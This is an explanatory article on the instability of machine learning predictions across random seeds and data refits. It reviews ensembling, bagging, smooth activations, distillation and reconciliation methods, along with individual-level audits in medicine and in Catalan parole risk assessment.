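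Experiments with larger models usually have few runs because each is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like reasoning biases in language models, used three seeds and notes that even this is rare. A standard deviation estimated from three runs has a standard error of about 50 percent, compared with 2 percent for Jordan's 1,000 runs. Three runs can therefore detect a large seed effect but can't rule out a moderate one.

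Chance may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Summers and Dinneen note that researchers in that field already regarded it as a serious barrier to reproducing results. In the image experiments, every run saw the same photographs, even if in a different order. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions usually determine what it sees next, so two runs that diverge early then learn from different data. Comparing seeds then measures the effects of the seed and of the different data together.

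## Methods that make repeated runs agree, and what they cost

Averaging several training runs usually reduces disagreement between runs without any loss of predictive fit, but it requires training and running several models. Other methods produce a single model that changes less between runs, but they often lose fit when applied strongly. Fixing the random seed is the easiest option, but the disagreement reappears when someone tries another seed. All of these methods address refitting, not altered inputs.

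### What averaging removes

Suppose m runs use the same data and differ only in their seeds. Run k's predicted risk for one patient is

fₖ = t + b + eₖ

where t is the patient's true risk, b is an error that all the runs share, and eₖ is run k's own deviation, which averages zero over seeds and has variance v. The seeds are independent, so the variances of the deviations add up to m × v. Averaging divides the summed deviation by m, and therefore its variance by m²:

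variance of the average = (m × v)/m² = v/m

The shared error remains because the average of m copies of b is still b. The ensemble's expected squared error is b² + v/m.

For example, if a patient's true risk is 20 percent, single runs might estimate it at 30 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging nine runs reduces the standard deviation to 2 points. Two such ensembles will nearly agree about her risk, but both will be about 10 points too high. The expected squared error falls only from 136 to 104, because 100 of it comes from the error that all the runs share.

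Averaging can't increase the expected squared error, but a vote on labels can make some cases worse. Of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, 60.7 percent classified test image 796 correctly and 36.2 percent classified image 776 correctly. In a vote among 101 of these networks, the right label would win a majority about 99 percent of the time for image 796 but only 0.2 percent of the time for image 776. The vote would be stable for both images but usually wrong for image 776.

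Churn falls more slowly than variance as more runs are averaged. A label can flip only if the average prediction is close to the threshold between two labels, and the width of this range is proportional to the standard deviation, √(v/m). If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, averaging two runs should cut churn by about 29 percent, and averaging five should cut it by about 55 percent.

### Resampling the training data

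Bagging also averages several models, but it fits each one to a different bootstrap sample, made by drawing training examples at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the training set. Each sample contains about 63 percent of the distinct examples, some of them more than once.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, compared bagging with other remedies on nine chemistry data sets. Small neural networks, trained on 304 to 4,658 examples, predicted properties such as whether a molecule is toxic. Every refit used new bootstrap samples to imitate collecting the data again. Two ordinary refits differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the data set, but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test cases.

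The table averages churn over the nine data sets, each split into training and test data in three ways. The paper's main table is presented as the same average, but its figures match a single split. A deep ensemble here is five networks with different starting values, all fitted to the same bootstrap sample.

| Method | Networks trained | Churn | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 13.8% | – |
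| Deep ensemble | 5 | 13.1% | +0.1 points |
| Bagging | 5 | 7.1% | no loss |
| Twin-bootstrap | 2 | 6.2% | −0.7 points |

Bagging with two networks cut churn by 28 percent, to 9.9 percent, almost exactly as the rough rule predicts. With five networks, it cut churn by 48 percent, a little less than predicted.

Two other common methods did no better than deep ensembles. Dropout averaging, which averages 20 predictions from one network with different parts switched off each time, had a churn of 14.1 percent. Weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over the second half of training, had a churn of 13.2 percent. Each of the three methods lowered churn on some data sets and raised it on others. The largest reductions came on a data set about whether certain porous materials withstand heat, where deep ensembles lowered churn from 21.8 to 17.6 percent and weight averaging to 17.9 percent.

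The variance formula explains why deep ensembles helped so little. All five networks train on the same bootstrap sample, so any peculiarity of that sample is part of their shared error b, which averaging does not reduce. The next refit uses a different sample, so b changes. Bagging gives each network its own sample, so the effects of the samples partly cancel. By the same rough rule, the small gain from deep ensembles suggests that seeds caused only about an eighth of the variance in these experiments and the training sample caused the rest.

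These results show that an ensemble has to vary whatever its user expects to change. A laboratory that retrains its model after every batch of experiments needs stability under new data, and averaging over seeds provides little of it. If the data stay the same and only the seed changes, the deviations of the networks in a deep ensemble are independent, and averaging them should work. The results don't show how well either deep ensembles or bagging would do in that case, because Prastalo and Jablonka always changed the sample.

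### Training two networks to agree

Prastalo and Jablonka's twin-bootstrap method trains two networks side by side on different bootstrap samples. It adds a penalty whenever their predicted probabilities differ, and averages their predictions at the end. With a penalty weight of zero, this is bagging with two networks. A larger weight makes the networks agree even where their samples would have led them to different predictions.

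They tried six weights on one data set and chose the largest that kept accuracy within 2 points of an ordinary network's. They then used that weight, 300, on the other eight data sets. On the heat-resistance data, it cut churn by 14.1 points but lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Tuning the weight separately for that data set gave a value of about 15, which cut churn by 9.2 points with no measurable loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from 15 to 300 therefore cut churn by another 4.9 points but lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

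The right weight also depends on the network. A weight of 300 lowered the accuracy of an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet by 26 points, while a weight of 10 preserved it. Developers who use such a penalty need to recheck accuracy whenever they change the data or the architecture. Bagging has no weight to set, and it worked on every type of network tested.

### When subbagging lowers accuracy

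Subbagging fits each model in an ensemble to a random part of the training data, drawn without replacement. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested it on verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives that help assign a cause of death where full autopsies are rare. The models assigned each death to one of five broad causes, and were trained on 6,115 deaths and tested on 1,726 deaths in Dar es Salaam. Each ensemble averaged 500 models, each fitted to half of the training data.

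To measure instability, Edelhertz and colleagues removed one death from the training data, refitted the model, and counted how many test labels differed from the original model's. They repeated this for 500 different deaths. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, subbagged | Instability, alone | Instability, subbagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 58.1 | 59.0 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
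| Boosted trees | 54.2 | 56.8 | 15.9 | 0.3 |
| Logistic regression | 59.3 | 60.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 51.7 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Decision tree | 56.8 | 54.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Heavily simplified tree | 41.4 | 49.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The neural network and the boosted trees became far more stable and slightly more accurate. The decision tree became 2.1 points less accurate and less stable. Half the data may be too little to fit a good tree here, and averaging can't recover patterns that all the trees miss. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. However, testing both versions on the same deaths makes the comparison more precise than that figure suggests.

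How much subbagging stabilizes the decision tree depends on how much the data change. When Edelhertz and colleagues refitted the tree to bootstrap samples instead of removing a single death, subbagging cut its instability from 31.7 to 12.5 percent. Someone who expects substantial changes to the data might accept 2 points less accuracy for that improvement. Larger subsamples may remove the need to choose between accuracy and stability, at least for some models. The neural network was about as stable when each subsample contained 95 percent of the data as when it contained 50 percent.

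In the same experiment, subbagging made one model depend on a random seed when it hadn't before. Naive Bayes, a simple model that multiplies together the evidence from each answer in the interview, was almost perfectly stable on its own. Its subbagged version was unstable even when Edelhertz and colleagues left the training data unchanged and only drew new subsamples. Increasing the ensemble from 500 to 2,500 models didn't help the least stable case, which still got a different label in about 98 percent of refits. Its two leading causes of death were so close that even a tiny amount of noise could reverse their order.

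The neural network's result is harder to explain. One death among 6,115 carries very little information, so 15.5 percent of the labels are unlikely to depend on it. Training probably magnified a small difference between runs, as Summers and Dinneen found when they changed one digit of one weight. If so, subbagging removed mostly run-to-run variation, but confirming this would require an experiment that changed only the starting values.

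### Giving more than one answer

Edelhertz and colleagues also tested a rule called the inflated argmax, which returns every label that a small change in the probabilities could make the most likely. If cancer and infection are almost tied, the rule returns both. Small changes can then reverse their order without changing the answer.

Applying the rule to the subbagged neural network reduced instability from 1.1 percent to almost zero. The rule returned an average of 1.06 causes per death. The share of deaths for which it returned only the correct cause fell from 59.0 to 57.0 percent, and the returned causes included the correct one for 61.0 percent of deaths.

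This improvement depends on the scoring. The main measure treats "cancer" and "cancer or infection" as fully consistent. Under a stricter measure that counts them as half different, instability was 1.2 percent, no better than without the rule. The lenient measure may be reasonable for a doctor who can consider two possible causes, but a statistician who must enter one cause in a register would still have to choose between them.

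### Reconciling models that are about equally good

A developer can also start from a Rashomon set, whose models already predict about equally well, and edit their predictions until they agree. Haghighat and colleagues did this with 25 models of several types, including logistic regression, tree ensembles and neural networks. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, has four steps:

1. Find the two models whose probabilities differ most on the validation data.
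2. Collect the cases where one model's probability exceeds the other's by more than a set amount, in whichever direction is more common.
3. Check which model predicts those cases worse, and shift its probabilities part of the way towards the actual outcomes and part of the way towards the original average of all 25 models.
4. Keep the shift only if it reduces that model's squared error, and apply it to test cases where the same two models differ in the same direction.

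Suppose model A gives a group of people an average risk of 70 percent and model B gives them 40 percent. The actual rate is 45 percent, and the average of all the models is 50 percent. If A has the larger error, and the actual rate and the models' average count equally as targets, A's probabilities fall by 22.5 points, to an average of 47.5 percent. The procedure repeats until the models nearly agree or no shift helps.

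The table shows percentage changes relative to a plain average of the 25 models. Disagreement is the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differ by more than 5 points, averaged over pairs.

| Prediction task | Disagreement after reconciliation | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy of best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | −99.7% | +0.28% | +0.37% |
| Rearrest within two years | −99.8% | −0.73% | +0.43% |
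| Residential mobility | −90.5% | +0.99% | −0.06% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.58% | +2.61% |

Reconciliation nearly eliminated disagreement, and accuracy rose on three of the four tasks. But the plain average is a weak baseline for the travel task, where picking the model with the best validation accuracy did as well as reconciliation. Reconciliation clearly beat the best single model only on residential mobility, and it was about 1 percent less accurate on rearrest.

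Haghighat and colleagues also tried two additions. Local patching shifts each model's predictions towards the outcomes of similar validation cases. On its own, it lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by up to 4.2 percent. They suggest this may be because they used only five similar cases. Outlier correction reverses the training label of anyone whose outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, then refits the models. This may remove recording errors, but it could also prevent the models from learning from outcomes that were unusual but real.

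The near-total agreement is between models in the same edited set. Haghighat and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds but didn't compare the final predictions between repetitions. Two teams that each trained and reconciled 25 models could still get different predictions for the same person, so these results don't establish that predictions remain stable when starting values change.

If a developer can list the whole Rashomon set, the seed hardly matters. Edelhertz and colleagues did this for small decision trees and took a vote among the trees. On data about home loans, removing 1,000 of the 7,844 training cases changed 4.1 percent of a single tree's predictions but only 0.5 percent of the vote's, and accuracy stayed at 85.8 percent. Subbagging was equally stable and had 85.7 percent accuracy. On artificial data built to allow many conflicting trees, 3.3 percent of subbagging's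 predictions changed, compared with 8.0 percent of the vote's. The Rashomon vote groups similar trees using k-means, which can depend on its starting centres, although Edelhertz and colleagues describe the vote as free of random steps. Listing every good model is also practical for only a few simple types of model, which don't include neural networks.

### Smoother networks

These ensembles all need several models, and Google's recommendation systems were already expensive to train, so its engineers looked for a way to make a single network more repeatable. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, traced much of the problem to the activation function, the rule that converts each internal unit's input into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope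 jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Shamir and Lin argue that this jump breaks the fitting problem into many regions with their own local optima, and that small differences early in training can lead two runs to different optima.

Their replacement, SmeLU, joins the two parts of ReLU with a curve:

- 0, if x ≤ −β
- (x + β)²/(4β), if x is between −β and β
- x, if x ≥ β

The slope now rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a range of width 2β. A larger β generally makes runs agree more, but if it is too large the network becomes nearly linear and can't distinguish items that users like from items they don't.

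Recommendation systems use the predicted probabilities themselves, for example to rank advertisements, so Shamir and Lin measure the difference between two models' probabilities as a percentage of their average. Predicted click rates of 1.0 and 1.2 percent differ by 18 percent on this measure. In one advertising system the results were:

| Design | Average difference between two runs |
|---|---|
| One ReLU network | 17% |
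| Three ReLU networks, averaged | 12% |
| One SmeLU network | 7.5% |

The SmeLU network was as accurate as the ensemble. With a smaller β, it matched the ensemble's 12 percent and reduced ranking errors by 0.3 percent, which Shamir and Lin consider a substantial gain for an already heavily optimised system. In another system, replacing an ensemble with one SmeLU network made training 33 percent faster. SmeLU can therefore improve agreement and fit while reducing computation when β is well chosen. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks*, an earlier paper from 2020, also found that smooth activations gave better compromises than ReLU, though the best activation function varied with the data and the network.

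The ensemble did worse than the variance formula predicts. Averaging three independent networks should have reduced the difference from 17 to about 10 percent. One possible reason is that engineers often make each network in an ensemble smaller to keep the total size constant, and smaller networks may vary more. Shamir and Lin report that, in their systems, ensembles are less accurate than a single network with the same number of parameters. Averaging avoids a loss of fit only if the developer can add parameters.

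Shamir and Lin say that SmeLU's benefits don't carry over if the starting values are very different or if the order of the training examples changes too much. In their controlled comparison, all the networks had identical starting values, and SmeLU reduced the average difference between runs from 12 to 7 percent with better accuracy than ReLU. The runs differed because thousands of operations finish in a slightly different order on a large computer system. Smoothing seems to prevent such small differences from growing, but two distant starting points can still lead to different local optima. The production results come from the company that developed the method and have no published error margins.

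### Copying the previous model

When a company updates a model, users notice changes from the old version more than differences between hypothetical reruns. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, reduce these changes by training the new model partly on the old one's predictions. For each training case, the new model's target is

λ × actual outcome + (1 − λ) × old model's probability

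Suppose the old model gave a patient a 30 percent risk of a disease and she stayed healthy. With λ = 0.5, her target is 15 percent instead of zero. If the true risk for patients like her is 20 percent, their targets average 25 percent, halfway between the true risk and the old prediction.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, among all models whose average difference from the old one stays within a chosen limit, the most accurate is a mixture of the true probabilities and the old model's, with the same λ for every case. In practice, the developer trains models with several values of λ and keeps the most accurate one that meets the limit.

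The mixture can also reduce predictive fit. In the example, λ = 0.5 halves the change from the old model but leaves half of its 10-point error. With λ = 0.2, the new prediction is 28 percent, which is closer to the old one and further from the truth. If the old model's probabilities were already right, copying them would not reduce fit. The worse the old model is, the more fit the developer gives up for each reduction in churn.

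A model also can't improve without some churn. If the old model is wrong on 10 percent of cases and the new one on 7 percent, at least 3 percent of the labels must change. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore concentrates on negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, since these disrupt users most. It describes distillation as the best available method that doesn't use an ensemble, but notes that reducing churn further requires limiting the new model's performance.

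Distillation can also make repeated runs agree, because every run imitates the same earlier model. But that model came from one seed too, and every run inherits its peculiarities. Shamir and Lin suggest copying an ensemble instead, because its predictions depend less on any single seed. The developer then has to train several networks, but users still need only one. In co-distillation, a related method, several networks train together and learn from one another's predictions. Shamir and Lin warn that this may lower accuracy by forcing the networks to agree on a solution that suits none of them.

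### Fixing the seed

A fixed seed makes a result repeatable without lowering expected accuracy, but it leaves the variance v in the formula unchanged. In Shamir and Lin's systems, fixing just the starting weights didn't solve the problem, and forcing every operation to run in the same order was impractical because the data sets were so large.

The disagreement hidden by a fixed seed can also return when the data change. With a fixed seed, a hospital's subbagged model would give identical labels on every run. But if one patient withdrew her record, the hospital would have to replace the subsamples that contained it, about half of the total. The labels of borderline patients could then change even if her record carried no useful information.

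A developer who can do only one more run can learn more by changing the seed, or the training sample if the data will change in use. Prastalo and Jablonka trained one extra model on a new bootstrap sample and ranked the test cases by how much the two models' predictions differed. The 30 percent of cases with the largest differences included 48 to 83 percent of the label changes seen across ten refits, depending on the data set. A person could review those cases before anyone acted on them.

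## Audits of predictions about individual people

Researchers refit a model many times, either from new starting values or on new training samples, and record each person's result separately to find out whose predictions depend on chance. A change from one fit to the next could decide a treatment or a parole request. Nearly all of these audits use recorded data, so they measure what refitted models would have predicted, not what doctors or judges went on to do. Only one of the methods described here also alters the inputs.

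### How one person crosses a threshold

Many decisions depend on whether a predicted risk reaches a threshold. Suppose a model predicts a complication for any patient whose estimated risk is at least 50 percent, and one patient's true risk is 48 percent. One fit estimates her risk at 47 percent and another at 53 percent, so her prediction reverses from no complication to a complication. The first prediction is right for 52 percent of patients like her and the second for 48 percent, so the reversal adds only 0.04 expected errors. In a test set of 10,000 patients, 500 such reversals in the same direction would lower expected accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If half of them went each way, expected accuracy wouldn't change.

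For a person with true risk p, reversing the prediction changes the expected number of errors by |2p − 1|. This is close to 1 when the outcome is nearly certain and zero when p is one half. Reversals therefore affect accuracy least for people near the 50 percent threshold, whose predictions are also the most likely to reverse.

Doctors often use much lower thresholds. A doctor who treats every patient with at least a 7 percent risk of death implicitly counts failing to treat someone who will die as about 13 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, since 0.93/0.07 is about 13. For a patient whose true risk is exactly 7 percent, treating and not treating then have the same expected harm. Disagreement close to a well-chosen threshold may therefore do little harm on average, though it still determines whether a particular patient is treated.

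### Simulated patients and heart attacks

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (March 2026) defines two measures for this kind of audit. The researchers refit each model 100 times and compute, for every patient:

- the prediction interval width, which is the 97.5th percentile of her 100 predicted risks minus the 2.5th percentile;
- the decision flip rate, which is the share of pairs of refits that put her on opposite sides of the threshold.

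The study gives the flip rate's range as 0 to 1, but its maximum is about one half. Even if the refits split 50 to 50, only 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs disagree.

The researchers generated the data for the simulated patients, so they knew the true risks. Each patient had five characteristics, two of them irrelevant, and the decision threshold was about 53 percent. The table gives the average interval width, in percentage points, for patients whose true risk was between 40 and 50 percent. "New data" means a fresh training sample for every refit, and "seed only" means the training data stayed the same.

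| Model | 500 cases, new data | 500 cases, seed only | 5,000 cases, new data | 5,000 cases, seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

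With 500 training cases, the larger network's predictions for the same patient could vary over a range of 49 points, nearly twice the range for logistic regression. Accuracy hardly differed: with new data for each refit, it averaged 73.4 percent for logistic regression with deterministic fitting and 73.0 percent for the larger network. With 5,000 cases, both reached 74.1 percent. Choosing the more stable model therefore did not reduce predictive fit. However, the comparison favours logistic regression because a logistic regression model generated the data, although the researchers describe the setting as moderately misspecified.

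With small samples, the seed alone caused much less variation than new training data did, although the researchers call the two comparable. In their table, the larger network's seed-only interval was 28 percent as wide as its interval under new data with 500 cases, and 60 percent as wide with 5,000. If the widths are proportional to standard deviations, the seed accounts for roughly 8 percent of the variance with 500 cases and 36 percent with 5,000. More data reduced the effect of the sample much faster than the effect of the seed, so the seed matters relatively more for a hospital with many records.

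The predictions of logistic regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent also varied with the seed. Its fitting problem is convex, but the algorithm takes noisy steps based on a few cases at a time and stops near the best solution instead of exactly on it. With 5,000 cases, its seed-only interval was wider than that of either neural network. Deterministic fitting eliminated this variation, and accuracy in the seed-only runs was 74.0 percent with both fitting methods.

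Decisions were also less stable under new data. With 500 training cases, the flip rate for the same group of patients was 30 percent for logistic regression with deterministic fitting and 40 percent for the larger network. With 5,000 cases, the rates were 10 and 16 percent. When only the seed changed, the larger network's rate was 6 to 7 percent at both sample sizes.

A wide interval doesn't always put a decision in doubt. Among patients with a true risk of 10 to 20 percent, the larger network's interval was 32 points wide with 500 cases and new data, but the flip rate was only 0.2 percent, because few refits reached the threshold. The width measures how poorly the data and the fitting procedure determine a patient's risk, not how uncertain the outcome is. If every refit estimates her risk at 45 percent, the width is zero, although nobody can say whether she will have the complication.

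The researchers then repeated the audit on GUSTO-I, a large trial of treatments for heart attacks, where 7 percent of patients died within 30 days and the threshold was about 7 percent. Neural networks again gave more scattered risks than logistic regression under all conditions. The scatter was largest among high-risk patients, and much of it lay well above the threshold, so it often left the decision unchanged. But it would still affect a doctor who uses the estimate itself, as some may when deciding how closely to monitor a patient. Accuracy is a weak check on whether the models are equally good here, because predicting that every patient will survive is 93 percent accurate. The researchers therefore also compared cross-entropy, a measure of error that uses the predicted probabilities, and found the models similar on that as well.

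### The bootstrap in clinical research

Medical statisticians were already checking how much individual predictions depend on the training sample. Richard Riley and Gary Collins set out a procedure in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023). The analyst draws many bootstrap samples from the original patients, repeats every step of building the model on each sample, and applies all the resulting models to the original patients. A plot of each patient's new predicted risks against the original one shows whose estimates are unstable. The average absolute difference between the new and original risks summarises the plot, and a second plot shows changes in classification.

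A hospital can do this with the data it already has. The 2026 study instead drew its training samples from a simulated population or from a trial much larger than the samples. That is closer to collecting the data again, but someone with only one small data set can't do it. For a neural network, the hospital also needs to train the model several times on the same data with different random seeds, to separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the sample.

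*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* also describes an earlier clinical experiment by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, who repeatedly trained the same deep network on identical data and got significantly different rankings of high-risk patients. If a hospital has places for only the 50 patients at highest risk, a patient can lose her place because other patients' estimates changed, even if her own stayed the same.

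### Released prisoners in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 43 characteristics of an inmate in a logistic regression and assigns a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Staff consider the result in their evaluations, which inform decisions about parole. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tests how much the predictions would depend on which model the authorities chose if they replaced the current one.

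Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. A person counted as a reoffender if they returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent reoffended. The candidate models were scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each characteristic, and a worse characteristic could never lower the score. Singh and Castillo first searched for the most accurate scoring system from ten different seeds. They then searched near each result for models whose balanced error, which weights errors on reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally, was at most one point worse on the training data. They ran this second search to equalise error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, not to make the models agree.

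The search produced 78 models. All of them made the same prediction for about 70 percent of the people in the test set, and the rest got conflicting predictions. Two models picked at random agreed on an average of 91 percent of people in the test set, so they disagreed on about 30 percent of those with conflicting predictions. Most people with conflicting predictions had scores close to the threshold. The points assigned to particular characteristics varied a lot between models, even though the models made mostly the same predictions.

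Singh and Castillo also prove how low the average agreement could be. For a large pool of models with average error e, it is at least about

1 − 2e(1 − e)

A single scoring model was wrong about 35 percent of the people in the test set. With that error rate, average agreement between models could have been as low as 54 percent. It was 91 percent, so the models mostly made the same mistakes. This makes the predictions consistent, but it does not protect a person for whom every model's prediction is wrong.

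The 30 percent figure probably underestimates how many people could get a different prediction from some equally good model. The search kept only a few models near each of ten starting points, and the solver ran out of time before proving that any of them was the best. The targeted search by Marx and colleagues found far more conflicts than ordinary fitting did. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they haven't tested, for each person, whether any acceptable model would reverse the prediction.

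They propose settling the conflicts by giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. This rule predicts that someone will reoffend only if all the models predict it. The table compares the rule with a single scoring model from the first search, averaged over the ten seeds. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Single model | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training data | 76.0 | 72.3 |
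| Accuracy, test data | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| Balanced accuracy, test data | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Reoffenders missed, test data | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, test data | 43.0 | 27.8 |

Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on the training data but rose by 6.6 points on the test data, largely because reoffenders made up about 55 percent of the training data and 29 percent of the test data. The training share was higher partly because people released after 2014 could be included only if they had already reoffended. A rule that flags fewer people gains accuracy whenever most people don't reoffend. If the test data had contained 55 percent reoffenders and the error rates had stayed the same, the single model would have been slightly more accurate, at about 71 percent against 70. Balanced accuracy, which weights reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally, barely changed.

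Among 1,000 people released, the lowest-risk rule would wrongly flag about 108 fewer people than the single model but miss about 41 more reoffenders. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this trade-off. RisCanvi itself was 71.5 percent accurate on the test data but missed 84 percent of reoffenders, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been 71 percent accurate. The comparison in the table combines two changes, the search for more equal error rates and the lowest-risk rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of consistency on errors.

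The rule may not be stable either. Adding models to the pool can only reduce the number of people flagged, so the rule's strictness depends on how long the developers search. A search from ten new seeds could also produce a different pool and different answers for borderline cases. Singh and Castillo measured agreement within smaller pools, but that agreement is not a measure of how often the rule's own answer would change.

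The study also does not measure how many parole decisions would have been different. Staff can overrule RisCanvi, which may correct some arbitrary scores. But Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave reasons, and prosecutors still used the original score to oppose release. Measuring the effect on decisions would require following what staff and courts did with each score in real cases.

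### A conflict ratio for each person

An audit that reports only the share of people with conflicting predictions treats a person on whom one model in 500 dissents the same as a person on whom the models are evenly split. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure that separates them. If n₁ models predict that a person will, say, repay a loan and n₀ predict that she won't, her conflict ratio is

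min(n₁, n₀)/(n₁ + n₀)

The measure is 0.002 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. They suggest it as one way for developers to report a system's accuracy for "specific persons", a phrase in the European Union's AI Act. An organisation using the model could compute it for a new applicant before deciding her case, because it doesn't depend on the true outcome.

The conflict ratio depends heavily on which models the developer trains. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues generated points in three separate clouds. One outer cloud contained only label 0 and the other only label 1. The middle cloud, with half of all the points, contained both labels in equal numbers, and no feature distinguished them, so the conflict ratio there should be 0.5. They then trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only the settings and the seed. The trees agreed far too often in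 the middle cloud because they had all learned the same chance patterns in one training sample. Just 200 trees trained on different bootstrap samples came much closer to 0.5.

This is the clearest evidence in these audits that agreement doesn't make a prediction right. A developer who changed only the seed would have concluded that many predictions in the middle cloud were reliable, when each was no better than a coin toss. The bootstrapped trees' disagreement there reflects real uncertainty, so making them agree wouldn't make them more accurate.

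The reference model's score in this experiment was also partly luck. Half of the points are unpredictable, so the best possible rule has an expected accuracy of about 75 percent, but the best tree scored 78.2 percent on 2,000 test points. Choosing the highest of thousands of scores would produce a gap of about that size by chance. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted every tree within 10 percentage points of that top score. They used the same margin on American census records, where the best tree predicted whether people had jobs with 77.6 percent accuracy, so a tree with 68 percent accuracy could count as comparably good. Some of the conflict in the census experiment may therefore come from trees that few developers would use. For neural networks and boosted trees on the same data, the researchers used a stricter margin of 2 points.

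Bootstrapping can also exaggerate conflict. On the census records, more people had a conflict ratio above 0.4 with bootstrapping than when each tree was trained on an entirely new sample. This is probably because bootstrap samples contained fewer distinct people, which makes trees less stable.

A small pool of models can still find most of the people who receive conflicting predictions. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared their method with a complete list of small decision trees for records from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. The more than 2 million trees on the list gave conflicting predictions for 52 percent of people, and a pool of 500 trees trained in the ordinary way did so for 48 percent. Both figures are well above the 30 percent in Catalonia. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because each had to satisfy extra conditions on its points and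 error rates, but the data and the type of model also differ.

### Which cases go to an expert

Once an audit has identified doubtful predictions, an organisation can send them to a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, study a rule for choosing them that takes account of both refitting and altered inputs. It uses an ensemble of models that differ only in their seeds and gives each case the score

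|average probability − 0.5| − average change in a model's probability when the input is altered slightly

Suppose the ensemble's average probability is 0.80, and small random alterations move the models' probabilities by 0.08 on average. The score is (0.80 − 0.50) − 0.08, or 0.22. If the threshold is 0.25, the case goes to an expert because its score is below the threshold.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the average of all the good models gives a case a high score, a small ensemble usually will too. However, the proof covers only cases on which every model's probability is close to the average. With ten models and the tolerance of 0.01 from their experiments, the part of the bound that depends on this closeness falls below 5 percent only if every model is within about 0.6 percentage points of the average. The guarantee therefore provides little assurance about people on whom the models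 disagree.

In one experiment, 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, and their average was wrong in about 17 percent of cases. Banerjee and colleagues set the threshold so that at most about 32 percent of cases would go to an expert. About 40 percent of errors were not sent for review with a single copy, compared with 25 percent with three copies and about 15 percent with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten copies. In the errors that all 100 copies left unreviewed, about 2.6 percent of all cases, the copies agreed on the wrong answer with enough confidence to pass the test. Because the copies differed only in their seeds, the rule may also miss conflicts that a new training sample would reveal, as the trees in the middle cloud did.

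Banerjee and colleagues also tested the rule on records used to predict people's incomes and bank customers' responses to marketing. In all their calculations they assume that the expert is right. This is reasonable for two sentences, which an expert can read, but nobody knows at the time of release whether a prisoner will reoffend in the next five years. According to Singh and Castillo, research by Portela and colleagues found that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate this risk, but that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals can overrule the model. Sending a borderline case to a person is therefore most likely to help when that person has relevant information that the models lack.

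## When giving up predictive fit is defensible

Giving up predictive fit is defensible when the developer gains something that matters more. Stability under altered inputs usually brings extra accuracy on those inputs, so the gain and the loss are in the same unit and easy to compare. A model that is more stable across starting values is often no more accurate on any kind of input, so the loss of fit needs another justification.

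### Premium and protection

Statisticians faced a similar choice long before neural networks. If a chemist measures the same sample four times and one reading is far from the others, it may be a blunder that would spoil the average. A fixed rule for dropping such readings protects against blunders but occasionally drops a good reading, which wastes information. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) compared such a rule to fire insurance, which a householder chooses by considering the premium, the protection and the danger of fire. The rule's premium is the percentage increase in the variance of the estimate when every reading is good, and its protection is the reduction in expected squared error when some readings are bad.

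Suppose each of the four readings has a known standard deviation of 1, so their average has a variance of 0.25. Anscombe calculated that dropping the most extreme reading whenever it is more than about 2.8 from the average raises the variance by 2 percent, to 0.255. If one reading is wrong by 10, the plain average has an expected squared error of 6.5. The rule almost certainly drops that reading, and the average of the remaining three has an expected squared error of about 0.33. The rule protects less well against smaller errors, and fails to drop a reading that is wrong by 3.7 about half the time.

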